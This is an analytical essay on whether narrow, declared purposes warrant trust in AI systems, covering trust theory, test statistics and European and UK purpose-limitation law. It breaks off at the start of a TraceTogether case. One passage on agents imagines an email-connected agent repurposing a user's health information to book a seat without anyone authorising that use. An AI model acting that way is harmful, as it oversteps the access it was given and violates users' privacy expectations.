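# Narrow, publicly understood purposes as grounds for trusting AI systems

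## What justified trust in a narrow-purpose AI system means

Some AI systems do only one job, such as looking for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. General-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, and companies build them into many products. In a common arrangement between these two, a company takes a general-purpose model, gives it a single job and tells the public what the job is. Such a system has a bounded purpose, meaning that the company confines it to a limited set of uses. The purpose is legible if the people the system affects can understand that purpose and would notice a breach.

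An AI system with a narrow, publicly understood purpose may deserve more trust than one that will attempt anything, since it may be easier to test and may do less damage. Or its simple label may only make it seem more trustworthy. Deciding between these requires an account of what justifies trust in an AI system, and the philosophers, computer scientists and engineers who have offered one disagree.

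### One assistant, four scopes

Suppose a pharmacy chain's app has a chat assistant that is only allowed to handle repeat prescriptions. A repeat prescription is a doctor's standing permission for a patient to get more of a medicine they already take. A patient types that their blood-pressure tablets are running out. The assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model, looks up the patient's record, checks that a repeat remains and sends the order to a pharmacist.

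"Repeat prescriptions only" is the declared scope, meaning the uses or actions that the provider says the system is for. The enforced scope is whatever remains possible once technical and legal limits apply, and it can be much wider. The chain's engineers may have limited what the assistant can do to the record by giving it no means of writing a new prescription. But the chat window still passes text to a model that can discuss almost anything, so unless someone has added a filter, the assistant may well answer a patient who asks whether ibuprofen goes with the tablets.

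Perceived scope is what users or the public believe the system can and will do. A patient used to a pharmacist behind a counter may assume that the assistant checks every order against the other medicines on the record and would flag a dangerous combination, though the chain never promised this. Tested scope is the range of use over which someone has checked how the system behaves. Suppose the chain ran 3,000 trial orders, all typed in English by adults ordering for themselves. A daughter who orders for her father is then inside the declared scope but outside the tested one, and she and the chain may not realise it.

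### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, distinguishes trust from reliance, which people often conflate in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is behaviour. A patient with no time to telephone may rely on the assistant without trusting it, and another may trust it but still walk to the counter. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A trustworthy system does what people rely on it to do, within stated limits.

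Trusting a system too much or too little causes problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which is sometimes less trust. A narrow purpose should therefore be judged by whether it supports justified trust, not by whether people like it. Trust is justified when a person holds it because of evidence that the system is trustworthy for the use in question.

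### What the system is supposed to do

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) hold that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a contract, which is some particular behaviour the user expects of it. A person trusts a model to keep a contract when they believe it can and accept the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. Jacovi and Miller want the contract to be explicit, and they count the context as part of it, since a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples whose features were rare in its training data.

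One of their examples suggests why a boundary might matter. A model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss. But if a lender learns that the model is right more often about some groups of loan applicants than about others, the lender can trust some of its answers, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. An honestly stated purpose is a crude way to make the same distinction. It separates repeat orders, where the results should be good, from everything else, where nobody vouches for them.

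Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. In practice, trust is warranted if making the model better or worse would change how much people trust it. Otherwise it is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. Warranted trust is close to justified trust, but the two differ when evidence is misleading. A patient who believes a false but careful-looking test report has some evidence for trusting the assistant, but that trust does not come from how the assistant performs.

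They see two routes to warranted trust. Users may understand the system's reasoning and find it sound, or they may learn how it has behaved on some cases and infer how it will behave on others. Patients will get little from the reasoning of a large language model, so for the pharmacy, trust has to rest mostly on the record of behaviour. That record warrants trust only if the test cases match the cases in which people will later depend on the system.

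On this account, trust in a system with no fixed function is warranted task by task. Someone may have warranted trust that a general chatbot will translate a menu, but not that it will read a scan. No contract covers everything the system might be asked to do, because testers have no defined set of cases to sample from when the standard is "does well at whatever anyone asks."

A company that writes its own contract can write an easy one. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) address this problem by deriving an AI system's obligations from its functions. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. An AI system has a design function, which its designers' intentions determine. It may also have an etiological function, meaning that earlier things of its kind did something useful, and this is part of why such things continue to exist.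 A knife has the function of cutting in both senses. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes precedence.

Their test case is a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as its designers planned, but it is still less trustworthy than an ordinary detector because people use such systems to find tumours. They object similarly to the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. On that view, a self-driving car that takes on no commitment to drive anyone anywhere could count as trustworthy, which they find implausible.

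This matters for narrow purposes because narrowing a system's purpose is partly a way of reducing its commitments. The chain may announce that its assistant does not check for dangerous combinations, but on Simion and Kelp's account, the announcement alone does not make the assistant trustworthy without the check. That depends on whether systems of its kind exist partly because they catch such combinations, and software this new probably has too little history for us to tell.

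It is even harder to say what a general-purpose model is for. Its designers intend it to be useful for nearly anything, and it may continue to exist partly because people enjoy using it, which gives someone asking about a drug dose no reason to trust its answer. The account does let context narrow the question. Someone who calls George a trustworthy babysitter is not judging his other qualities, and one can ask in the same way whether a model is trustworthy as a translator.

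Even a narrow function can fail to justify trust, because it can run against the interests of the person who trusts the system. If the chain built its assistant to sell as many refills as possible, and assistants of that kind spread because they sell refills, then an order the patient no longer needs would count as a success. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a health insurer that uses a scoring system to estimate each customer's risk of illness and raises premiums accordingly. The system's purpose is narrow and easy to understand, but a customer would still have reason to distrust it, even if independent agencies had certified it, because the insurer gains when the scores are high.

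Lee and See start instead with the information on which people base their trust in automation, which they divide into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers made it, and whether people are using it within the range the designers intended. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Purpose differs from the other two because it concerns the user's conduct as much as the machine's. Lee and See compare it to faith in another person's goodwill, and say it often depends on whether anyone has told the user what the designers intended.

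They therefore recommend showing people what the automation is for and the range of its applications, in terms of the users' own goals. They also accept that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can judge more accurately when to rely on it. This is an argument for narrow systems, though their evidence comes largely from cockpits and control rooms.

When an AI system has no fixed function, its purpose gives people almost no grounds for trust, because hardly any use falls outside what its designers intended. Its process helps little, because few people can follow the computation inside a large model. That leaves its performance, which has to be judged one task at a time. Paaßen and colleagues go further, arguing that any traditional notion of reliability breaks down because people use large language models far beyond the purpose of their training. This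 seems a bit strong now that developers train and test general models on a very wide range of tasks, but it holds for any use that nobody has tested.

Some of the experiments that Lee and See review suggest that people can fit their trust to one part of a system. A fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, so a known limit need not drive users away. However, those operators were working with distinct controllers, while a chat window looks the same whether the question is about a repeat order or a rash.

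### Whether "trust" is the right word

All of this assumes that people can sensibly trust a machine. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) denies this, and its argument applies to the pharmacy assistant because it concerns narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks. On Ryan's analysis, trusting another person involves having confidence in them, believing they are competent, and being vulnerable to what they do. It also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that they act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI systems can meet the first three conditions, but they cannot betray anyone or act from goodwill or obligation, so people rely on them rather than trust them.

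*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) illustrates the difference between relying on someone and trusting them with a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and counts on her doing so again. The thief relies on her, but it would be strange to say that he trusts her in the way a patient trusts the doctor who has supported him through fifteen years of chronic illness. Ryan also has a practical worry that if people call the machine trustworthy, its makers may escape responsibility when it fails.

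Simion and Kelp think that such demands rely too heavily on human psychology. People ask whether a factory robot or a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that question has an answer, which would not change if we learned that the machine has no will. Jacovi and Miller speak of trust in AI for a different reason, which is that users attribute intentions to AI systems but not to a stool. Users do attribute such intentions, but Ryan could reply that their trust is then misplaced, and makes that objection to a similar proposal.

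*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest reply to arguments like Ryan's. It divides accounts of trust into two families. Motivational accounts require the trusted party to have the right motives or obligations, which makes "trustworthy AI" a category mistake. Epistemic accounts reduce trust to well-founded expectations about performance, but have trouble distinguishing it from reliance. One epistemic account the paper discusses, by Ferrario and colleagues, distinguishes the two by monitoring: a doctor who keeps checking a diagnostic system merely relies on it, and trusts it after the checking stops. Zanotti and colleagues prefer to treat trust in people and trust in AI systems as two notions with a common core, and would use "trustworthy AI" to capture the ethically significant aspects of how people design and use these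 systems.

For narrow-purpose systems, the choice between "trust" and "reliance" matters rather little. Nearly everything in the earlier accounts would still hold if "justified reliance" replaced "justified trust" throughout. The point about responsibility would hold too, and narrowness is relevant to it because people make a commitment when they declare a system's scope. If a pharmacy chain announces an assistant for repeat prescriptions and then has it push vitamin supplements, patients can reasonably feel betrayed by the chain, whatever they think of the software. A company that offers help with anything commits itself to much less.

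Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, look for an account of trustworthiness that requires more than reliability but less than full moral agency. They regard an AI system as complex, distributed and part of an institution, and they argue that it is a candidate for trustworthiness only when it informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. A trustworthy system is competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts of the decision, and it gives the public evidence of both.

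The pharmacy assistant passes this test when it helps decide whether a patient may have another month's supply, but not when it recites opening hours, even though the same model produces both replies. Tying trustworthiness to a use in this way seems right. The restriction to eligibility decisions looks too narrow, though, since a self-driving car makes no such decisions and its passengers still have an obvious interest in whether it is trustworthy. The demand for public evidence is worth keeping in any case, because an assistant may be fit for its job while patients have no way of knowing that it is.

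### What a bound could change in fact

If justified trust needs evidence about a particular use, restricting a system to a narrow purpose could help in at least three ways. It can limit the damage, make it easy to recognise when the system goes outside that purpose, and let someone test the system across all its uses.

An assistant that has no means of writing new prescriptions cannot write a wrong one, however badly the model misreads a message. This benefit depends only on the enforced scope, because stating a purpose on a website does not restrict what the assistant can do. Security engineers apply the same principle, called least privilege, when they give a program only the access its task needs. Errors within a narrow purpose can still be serious. For example, a repeat order for a blood thinner at the wrong strength can kill someone.

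A narrow purpose also makes breaches easier to spot. If an assistant for repeat prescriptions starts asking about a patient's income, the patient and the pharmacist who reads the log can both see that something is wrong without knowing anything about computing. A general chatbot might have a good reason to ask, such as helping the user with a budget. But this works only for departures from the job, not for mistakes in doing it. A tablet of the wrong strength looks like an ordinary repeat, and a patient who doesn't notice the mistake will take it. Spotting a breach also achieves little unless somebody can then stop the system or correct the error.

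I think most engineers would say that testing is the strongest of the three. It is also the one whose limits can be quantified.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose all 3,000 of the chain's trial orders went through correctly. Let *p* be the assistant's true failure rate on such orders. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

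The bound holds only for orders like the ones in the test. Let *s* be the share of real use that is unlike them, such as orders sent by voice message, written in Polish, or placed by the daughter for her father. The tests don't measure how often the assistant fails on these, so the only guaranteed ceiling on its failure rate for that share is 100%. The ceiling for all use is then (1 − *s*) × 0.1% + *s*.

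| Share of real use unlike the tests | Ceiling after 3,000 clean tests | Ceiling after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.01% |

If a tenth of real use falls outside the tested range, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate rises a hundredfold, and ten times as much testing within that range hardly lowers it. This limit assumes that the assistant fails on every unfamiliar order. An assistant that runs on a capable model will very likely do much better, but the evidence for that comes from what people already know about the model, not from the 3,000 tests.

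The chain could extend its tests to cover the missing orders, or it could filter those orders out and pass them to a pharmacist. If the filter catches nine in ten of them, the rest make up 1% of all requests, and the ceiling on the assistant's own failures drops to about 1.1% of requests. The filter brings the enforced scope closer to the tested one. Someone must also test the filter, and "nine in ten" is an estimate with a margin of error.

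Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 trials were 300 orders, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of an order always succeeded or failed together, then the chain has only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to general systems, so it supports narrow ones less than it first appears to. A developer could draw 3,000 requests at random from all those people make to a general chatbot, check every answer, find no failures and claim the same 0.1% for that mixture of use. Jacovi and Miller regard examples from actual use as the most faithful evidence of general behaviour, so long as use does not drift. A narrow purpose still helps because the mixture will probably drift less, and because a checker can say what counts as a failure, such as the wrong medicine or a repeat prescription that the doctor has withdrawn.

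An overall error rate is also less informative for a general system. A chatbot could get every question about doses wrong and still stay within 0.1%, if those questions made up no more than one in a thousand requests. The pharmacy's system could likewise fail on rare medicines without exceeding that rate, but a tester can list the medicines and try each one.

### The look of expertise

Narrow systems may instead appeal to people because narrowness suggests expertise, as the title "cardiologist" does, even if the systems have none of these benefits. An assistant called "Prescription Specialist" sounds as though someone trained it on prescriptions, but a general-purpose model with a paragraph of instructions and a new logo could have the same name. Experiments on specialist labels are relevant to how readily users would notice the difference.

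Jacovi and Miller describe a similar case, in which a user trusts a model because its interface is polished. Polish and accuracy tend to go together, since well-funded projects can afford both, so the user will often be right. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if someone made the model worse and left the interface the same. Jacovi and Miller cite an example in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Lee and See similarly report that in an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation.

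The hypotheses can be told apart by measuring people's trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again, as Jacovi and Miller propose. To test scope, an experimenter could give two groups of patients an assistant with the same name and declared purpose, but remove the enforcement for one group so that its assistant will answer anything. To learn of the difference, the patients would need to spend time with the assistant or see honest test results. If trust then falls in the group without enforcement, some of it came from the bound. If trust stays level, it more likely came from the name. Both could affect the same patient, in which case the size of the fall roughly measures how much trust came from the bound.

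## Purpose limitation in European and British data law

European law has tried for half a century to hold organisations to the purposes they declare. In 1973 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, resolved that private data banks should use personal information only for the purposes for which they had stored it, unless they had authorisation to do otherwise. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data-protection regulators, traced the rule from that resolution through a 1981 treaty and a 1995 EU directive in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The current version of the rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it.

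The rule, which lawyers call purpose limitation, governs personal data, not software. The pharmacy chain may well break it by searching patients' messages for people who might buy vitamins, but a bad answer about ibuprofen from the chain's assistant would not break it. Patients would want more than this from a bounded assistant, but few other fields have given declared purposes legal force for so long.

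### Specified, explicit and legitimate

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it afterwards in ways incompatible with those purposes.

A purpose is specified if, by the time the organisation collects the data, it has defined the purpose in enough detail for someone to tell which uses it covers. The Working Party gave four examples that are usually too vague: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". A shopper who reads that a retailer keeps her messages to improve users' experience cannot tell whether that means moving a button on the checkout page or training a chatbot. A more detailed statement may not help her if it is full of legal disclaimers.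 The Working Party preferred layered notices, which give the main points briefly in plain words and link to the detail.

To be explicit, a purpose has to be stated openly, in words that the organisation's staff, the regulator and the people concerned would all understand the same way. To be legitimate, it has to comply with the law in the broadest sense, including employment, consumer and anti-discrimination law.

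The Working Party said that where a notice is misleading or inconsistent, regulators should work out the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect, however carefully the company's lawyers drafted its documents. So the declared scope is the main evidence of what an organisation may do with data, but what people understand the scope to be also counts. This is unusual, because in most settings where companies describe what an AI system is for, a user's mistaken but reasonable belief about its purpose does not count in this way.

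### When a new use is compatible

The law forbids incompatible uses, which is looser than requiring every use to match the original purpose. The Working Party gave the example of a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. Using a customer's address and bank details each week for delivery and payment needs no analysis. Sending her vouchers for the shop's dairy products needs some analysis, as does passing her details to a friendly butcher, though the conclusion may differ. Secretly giving bigger discounts to customers with Windows computers than to Apple users is very likely incompatible.

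Where it is unclear whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to consider. They apply unless the new use rests on the person's consent or on a law that meets certain conditions. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible, provided that the organisation has suitable safeguards.

Suppose an online furniture shop holds 200,000 transcripts of customer-support chats. The shop tells customers in its privacy notice that it uses the chats to answer their questions and sort out their orders. It now wants to train a general assistant on the transcripts and sell it to other companies. The assistant will draft emails, plan holidays and do whatever else its buyers ask.

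The first factor in the regulation is any link between the old purpose and the new one. The link is weak here because the customers were writing about late sofas, and most of the assistant's uses will be unrelated to furniture or even shopping. It would be much closer if the shop wanted to train an assistant that only answers its own customers' support questions.

The next factor is the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation. The Working Party asks what a reasonable person in the customer's position would expect, what is customary, and how much choice the customer had. Someone whose wardrobe arrived without hinges has to contact the shop that sold it. They would expect an employee to read the chat and perhaps a manager to review it, but few would expect their words to help build a product for strangers.

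The nature of the data also matters, because more sensitive information leaves less room for a compatible new use. Even routine support chats can contain sensitive details. One customer explains that she needs help with the boxes because she has just had back surgery, and another that the delivery must not come while her ex-husband is at the house. The first is health data, one of the special categories to which the GDPR gives extra protection. Such details are hard to find and remove in free text.

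The fourth factor is how the new use could help or harm the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which replaced the Working Party, warned in Opinion 28/2024 that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that someone may be able to extract it. In the worst case, a buyer of the assistant could see a customer's address. Most customers would never notice any harm, and some might benefit from better software.

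Finally, the shop's safeguards matter, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The shop could remove addresses and order numbers, delete chats that mention health, let customers object before training starts, and test whether the finished model repeats anyone's text. These measures would reduce the harm, but they would not make holiday planning any more closely related to missing hinges.

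The five factors have no fixed weights, so they can't be added up into a score. The shop's own support assistant is defensible with filtering, clear notice and a way to object. The general assistant looks incompatible to me on the first two factors, and good safeguards would probably not change that, so the shop should ask customers for consent or find other data.

No EU-wide ruling settles the example. The EDPB's opinion did not analyse the compatibility test and told national regulators to assess whether it applies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover data that developers take from outside sources, not an organisation's own data, such as these transcripts. The closest guidance comes from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, the ICO says that a developer who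 reuses training data for another model must consider whether this is compatible with the original purpose, and that a key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing began. The ICO expects the assessment to be easier to carry out for organisations that deal directly with the people concerned, as the furniture shop does, though it may not be easier to pass.

### Purposes for general-purpose models

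A developer that trains a model from scratch often does not know what other companies will build with it. The ICO therefore divides the work into stages and requires a purpose for each. It treats gathering scraped data, developing a model and developing an application based on that model as separate purposes, even if one company does all three. It considers "developing a generative AI model" too broad a purpose to explain why the developer needs particular kinds of data. The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define at the early stages, but still expects developers to consider what kinds of deployment could result and what the model will be able to do. *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (SCL, 2024) reports that the ICO kept this position after consultation.

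The EDPB takes a similar view. Even if the developer has not decided on the final use, some of its context should already be clear, and regulators should expect the developer to describe it. This might include the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer will use it internally or sell it, and whether the main aim is research or commerce.

In July 2026 the EDPB addressed general-purpose models whose precise use nobody has decided. Its recommendation concerns the developer's "legitimate interest", the benefit a company invokes to justify processing data without consent. The EDPB distinguishes this interest from the purpose of the processing. It recommends that the developer state the objective of the work, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the 2024 opinion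 did not address this point. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

This advice is practical, but it gives the public little information about how a model will be used. "We are developing a commercial model for outside customers" rules out almost none of the uses that might worry someone. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) describes a wider gap in the guidelines between the difficulties the EDPB admits and the requirements it still imposes. A regulator could instead insist on a list of uses, but the list would be either false or endless.

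### Purposes for agents

The same problem arises when organisations use agents, which pursue goals by choosing and taking actions through software tools. One new risk the ICO lists in its January 2026 report on agents is that organisations will set purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that the report is early thinking, not formal guidance.

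Organisations may be tempted to give an agent a broad purpose because they cannot foresee what it will need. For example, an employee might ask an agent with access to her work email to book a trip to Lisbon. If the agent finds a message to her manager about a knee operation and picks an aisle seat near the front, she may be grateful, but it has used health information from one setting in another, and nobody decided that it should. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the same report, anticipates agents that repurpose information or seek out new information without a person's knowledge. It recommends specifying a purpose at each stage and carefully choosing which tools and databases an agent can reach, which it likens to least privilege. Organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day.

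*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish regulator AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data. One agent can serve several processing activities, and one activity can combine an agent with other software and human staff. On this view, data law attaches purposes to each activity rather than to the agent. The AEPD lists measures such as policies on access to an organisation's information, separate compartments in the agent's memory and lists of approved services. A company that adopts them partly enforces the purposes it declares. Without them, the agent's instructions may be the only thing that stops data from one activity being used in another.

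### Changes to the rule on further use

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, and the government brought its main data-protection provisions into force in February 2026. The Act moves the compatibility test into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR and keeps essentially the same five factors. It also lists uses that count as compatible without weighing those factors, including detecting crime, responding to an emergency, safeguarding a vulnerable person and assessing tax. Ministers can extend the list by regulation. If an organisation first collected the data on the basis of consent, it will usually have to ask for consent again before using them for a new purpose.

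Training an AI model is not on the list, so the furniture shop would still have to go through the factors. It might instead claim to be doing scientific research, which under the Act includes commercial research and technological development that can reasonably be called scientific. Calling a general assistant for sale "research" would be hard to justify, but a company with a laboratory and a published method would have a better case. Under the Act, compatibility alone does not make a use lawful.

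The EU has not yet changed its rule. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's November 2025 package, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to cut the cost of compliance. Research and statistics now count as "not incompatible" with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Under the Commission's text, they would count as compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) factors, and a new definition of scientific research would allow for commercial aims. The package would also confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. That concerns the legal basis for using data, so it would not by itself make an incompatible purpose compatible.

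The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and simplify AI training. Rudl is more critical, arguing in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection", 2026) that the position weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, so in December 2026 the 2016 wording of the rule remains in force.

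### Why purpose matters

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the main theory behind the intuition that data should be used only for the purpose for which it was collected. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or control, and that what is appropriate depends on the norms of the social context, such as medicine, friendship or shopping.

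Describing an information flow means identifying its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells her doctor about her drinking in confidence, so that the doctor can treat her. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks a norm. Nissenbaum treats such a break as a reason to presume against the new practice. Defenders can overcome this presumption by showing that the practice serves the values of the context better than the old one did, as sharing records between two hospital departments might.

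This explains why customers could object to the furniture shop's plan even if nothing leaked. They sent their messages to a support desk to get a problem solved, and the shop would be passing them on under different terms. The theory also requires more than an honest purpose statement. If a clinic clearly announced that it sells patients' diagnoses to their employers, everyone would understand the purpose, and it would be specified and explicit, but it would still be wrong. The GDPR has to rule out such cases through the word "legitimate" and its references to context and expectations.

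The theory is harder to apply to new technology, though, because norms take time to form. Nobody has a settled expectation about what happens to a conversation with a chatbot, and if companies train on conversations for long enough, people may come to expect it. General assistants add to the difficulty because a user may ask about a tax return, a rash and a wedding speech in one afternoon, and these belong to contexts with different norms. An assistant for repeat prescriptions stays within one context, whose norms patients already know from using a pharmacy. This advantage of a narrow purpose does not depend on how good the model is.

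### Whether the rule can fit machine learning

In *Incompatible: The GDPR in the Age of Big Data* (2017), law professor Tal Zarsky argues against purpose limitation because analysts of large datasets look for patterns that nobody imagined when the data was collected. An organisation therefore cannot name the purpose in advance without giving up much of the benefit. Bhatti (2024) extends the argument to general-purpose models in *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She argues that the uses of such models are unknown by definition, so the ICO should apply the rule to organisations that fine-tune a model (train it further) for a particular deployment, not to the general-purpose models themselves.

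The Working Party had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2013, when the worry was "big data". It warned that weakening the principle merely because it had become a challenge to apply would be a dangerous pitfall, since the other data-protection rules depend on it. For example, nobody can say whether a company holds more data than it needs without knowing what the data are for. Abandoning the principle would therefore weaken the other rules, but this does not show that the principle can work.

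Michèle Finck and Asia Biega offer a more technical reply in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They argue that data-driven systems could use much less personal data than they do, though they also find obstacles and trade-offs in putting the two principles into effect. Their argument is easiest to accept for a system with a defined task, such as recommending films, because an engineer can remove some data and measure whether the recommendations get worse. A general-purpose model has no single measure of performance, and almost any text might help it with some task.

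The dispute is over what a purpose must specify. If it must name the final uses, Bhatti is right that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot supply one. If it need only describe the activity, as the ICO and EDPB accept in part, the developer can comply, but the description rules out very little. Under Bhatti's alternative, the rule would not protect the people whose data was used in the original training at that stage, and a pharmacy that later fine-tunes the model could not restore that protection. It seems better to conclude that the rule can set a boundary outsiders can check when a system has one task, but that for a general-purpose model it mostly makes the developer explain and document its choices. That is useful, but it is a weaker reason for trust. Whether a purpose should also bind whoever reuses a finished model is a separate dispute.

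### What enforcement decisions show

If a stated purpose is meant to justify trust, violating it should have consequences, and sometimes it does. In 2019 the Belgian regulator fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to email addresses that residents had given him in a planning matter. The case was easy because the purpose was narrow and the breach was visible to the residents, who knew why the mayor had their addresses and received the election messages themselves.

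The French regulator fined Google €50 million in 2019, after complaints from two campaign groups, partly because Google had described its purposes too generically for users to understand what it did with their data. Formally, Google breached the rules on transparency and consent, not the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b). Regulators can often use these related rules against poorly defined purposes, so counting only fines for purpose limitation would understate how much the requirement matters.

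The case of Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, is closer to the furniture shop's problem. After a server fault in 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and did not delete it once the fault was fixed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because customers have an interest in a subscriber system that works. The court looked at how the uses were actually connected and did not require the contract to mention testing. Keeping the copy for longer than the tests required broke a separate rule on how long data may be stored.

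Digi learned of the problem when an ethical hacker got into the database and reached the data of some 322,000 people. None of them could have noticed the extra copy from their phone bills. Most reuse of data for AI training is more like this than like the mayor's emails. The data stay on the company's servers and the service looks the same to customers. A clear purpose helps people notice a breach only if they can see the breach. For other breaches, trust has to rest on audits, whistleblowers and regulators with access to the company's systems. These three cases cannot show how often such checks catch anything, because undetected breaches don't lead to decisions.

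### Whether people read purpose statements

Most people do not read privacy notices closely. In a 2019 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, 13% of respondents said they read privacy statements in full, 47% in part and 37% not at all. These self-reported figures probably overstate how much people read. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that it would take an American internet user about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited.

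For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 participants to join a social network that did not exist. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service included clauses requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment and allowing their data to be shared with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 98% of participants missed these clauses. People may take more care with a bank or a clinic, since joining a network for a study carries little risk, but that would not close the gap between 73 seconds and half an hour.

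Better drafting would improve privacy notices only up to a point. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox" in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and one that includes them is too long. A single-purpose service partly avoids this problem because it has less to explain. "We use your messages to handle your repeat prescription and for nothing else" is short and could be complete. A general assistant's provider could not truthfully describe its use of messages in so short a sentence.

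In the EDPB's view, a notice containing the legally required information is not enough to show that people can reasonably expect a particular use of their data. This protects people who never read the notice, but it implies that they may never learn the declared purpose.

A few people who read privacy documents carefully can still protect those who do not. The French case began with campaign groups that had studied Google's documents on behalf of users who had not, and a patient may reasonably trust a pharmacy because she believes that somebody checks how it uses her data. By Jacovi and Miller's test, her trust is warranted only if misuse of her data would reduce it, so somebody would have to discover the misuse and she would have to hear about it.

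In *Persistent Misperceptions* (2018), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper analysed US surveys from 2003 to 2015 and found that many Americans took the mere existence of a privacy policy to mean that a website would not share their information without permission. A privacy policy can allow such sharing. Those respondents trusted a promise that the company had not made, and a clearer purpose statement would have corrected them only if they had read it.

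## Reuse of data and trained models for a second purpose

### TraceTogether and the police

In 2020, Singapore's government promised that its health ministry would use any data people shared from the TraceTogether app solely for contact tracing, but it had to take the promise back within a year. The phone app, released that March, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could find people exposed to COVID-19. The promise appeared in the app's privacy statement. Gerald Giam, in the speech *TraceTogether and police investigations*, recalled that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, had said the same at a press conference that June.

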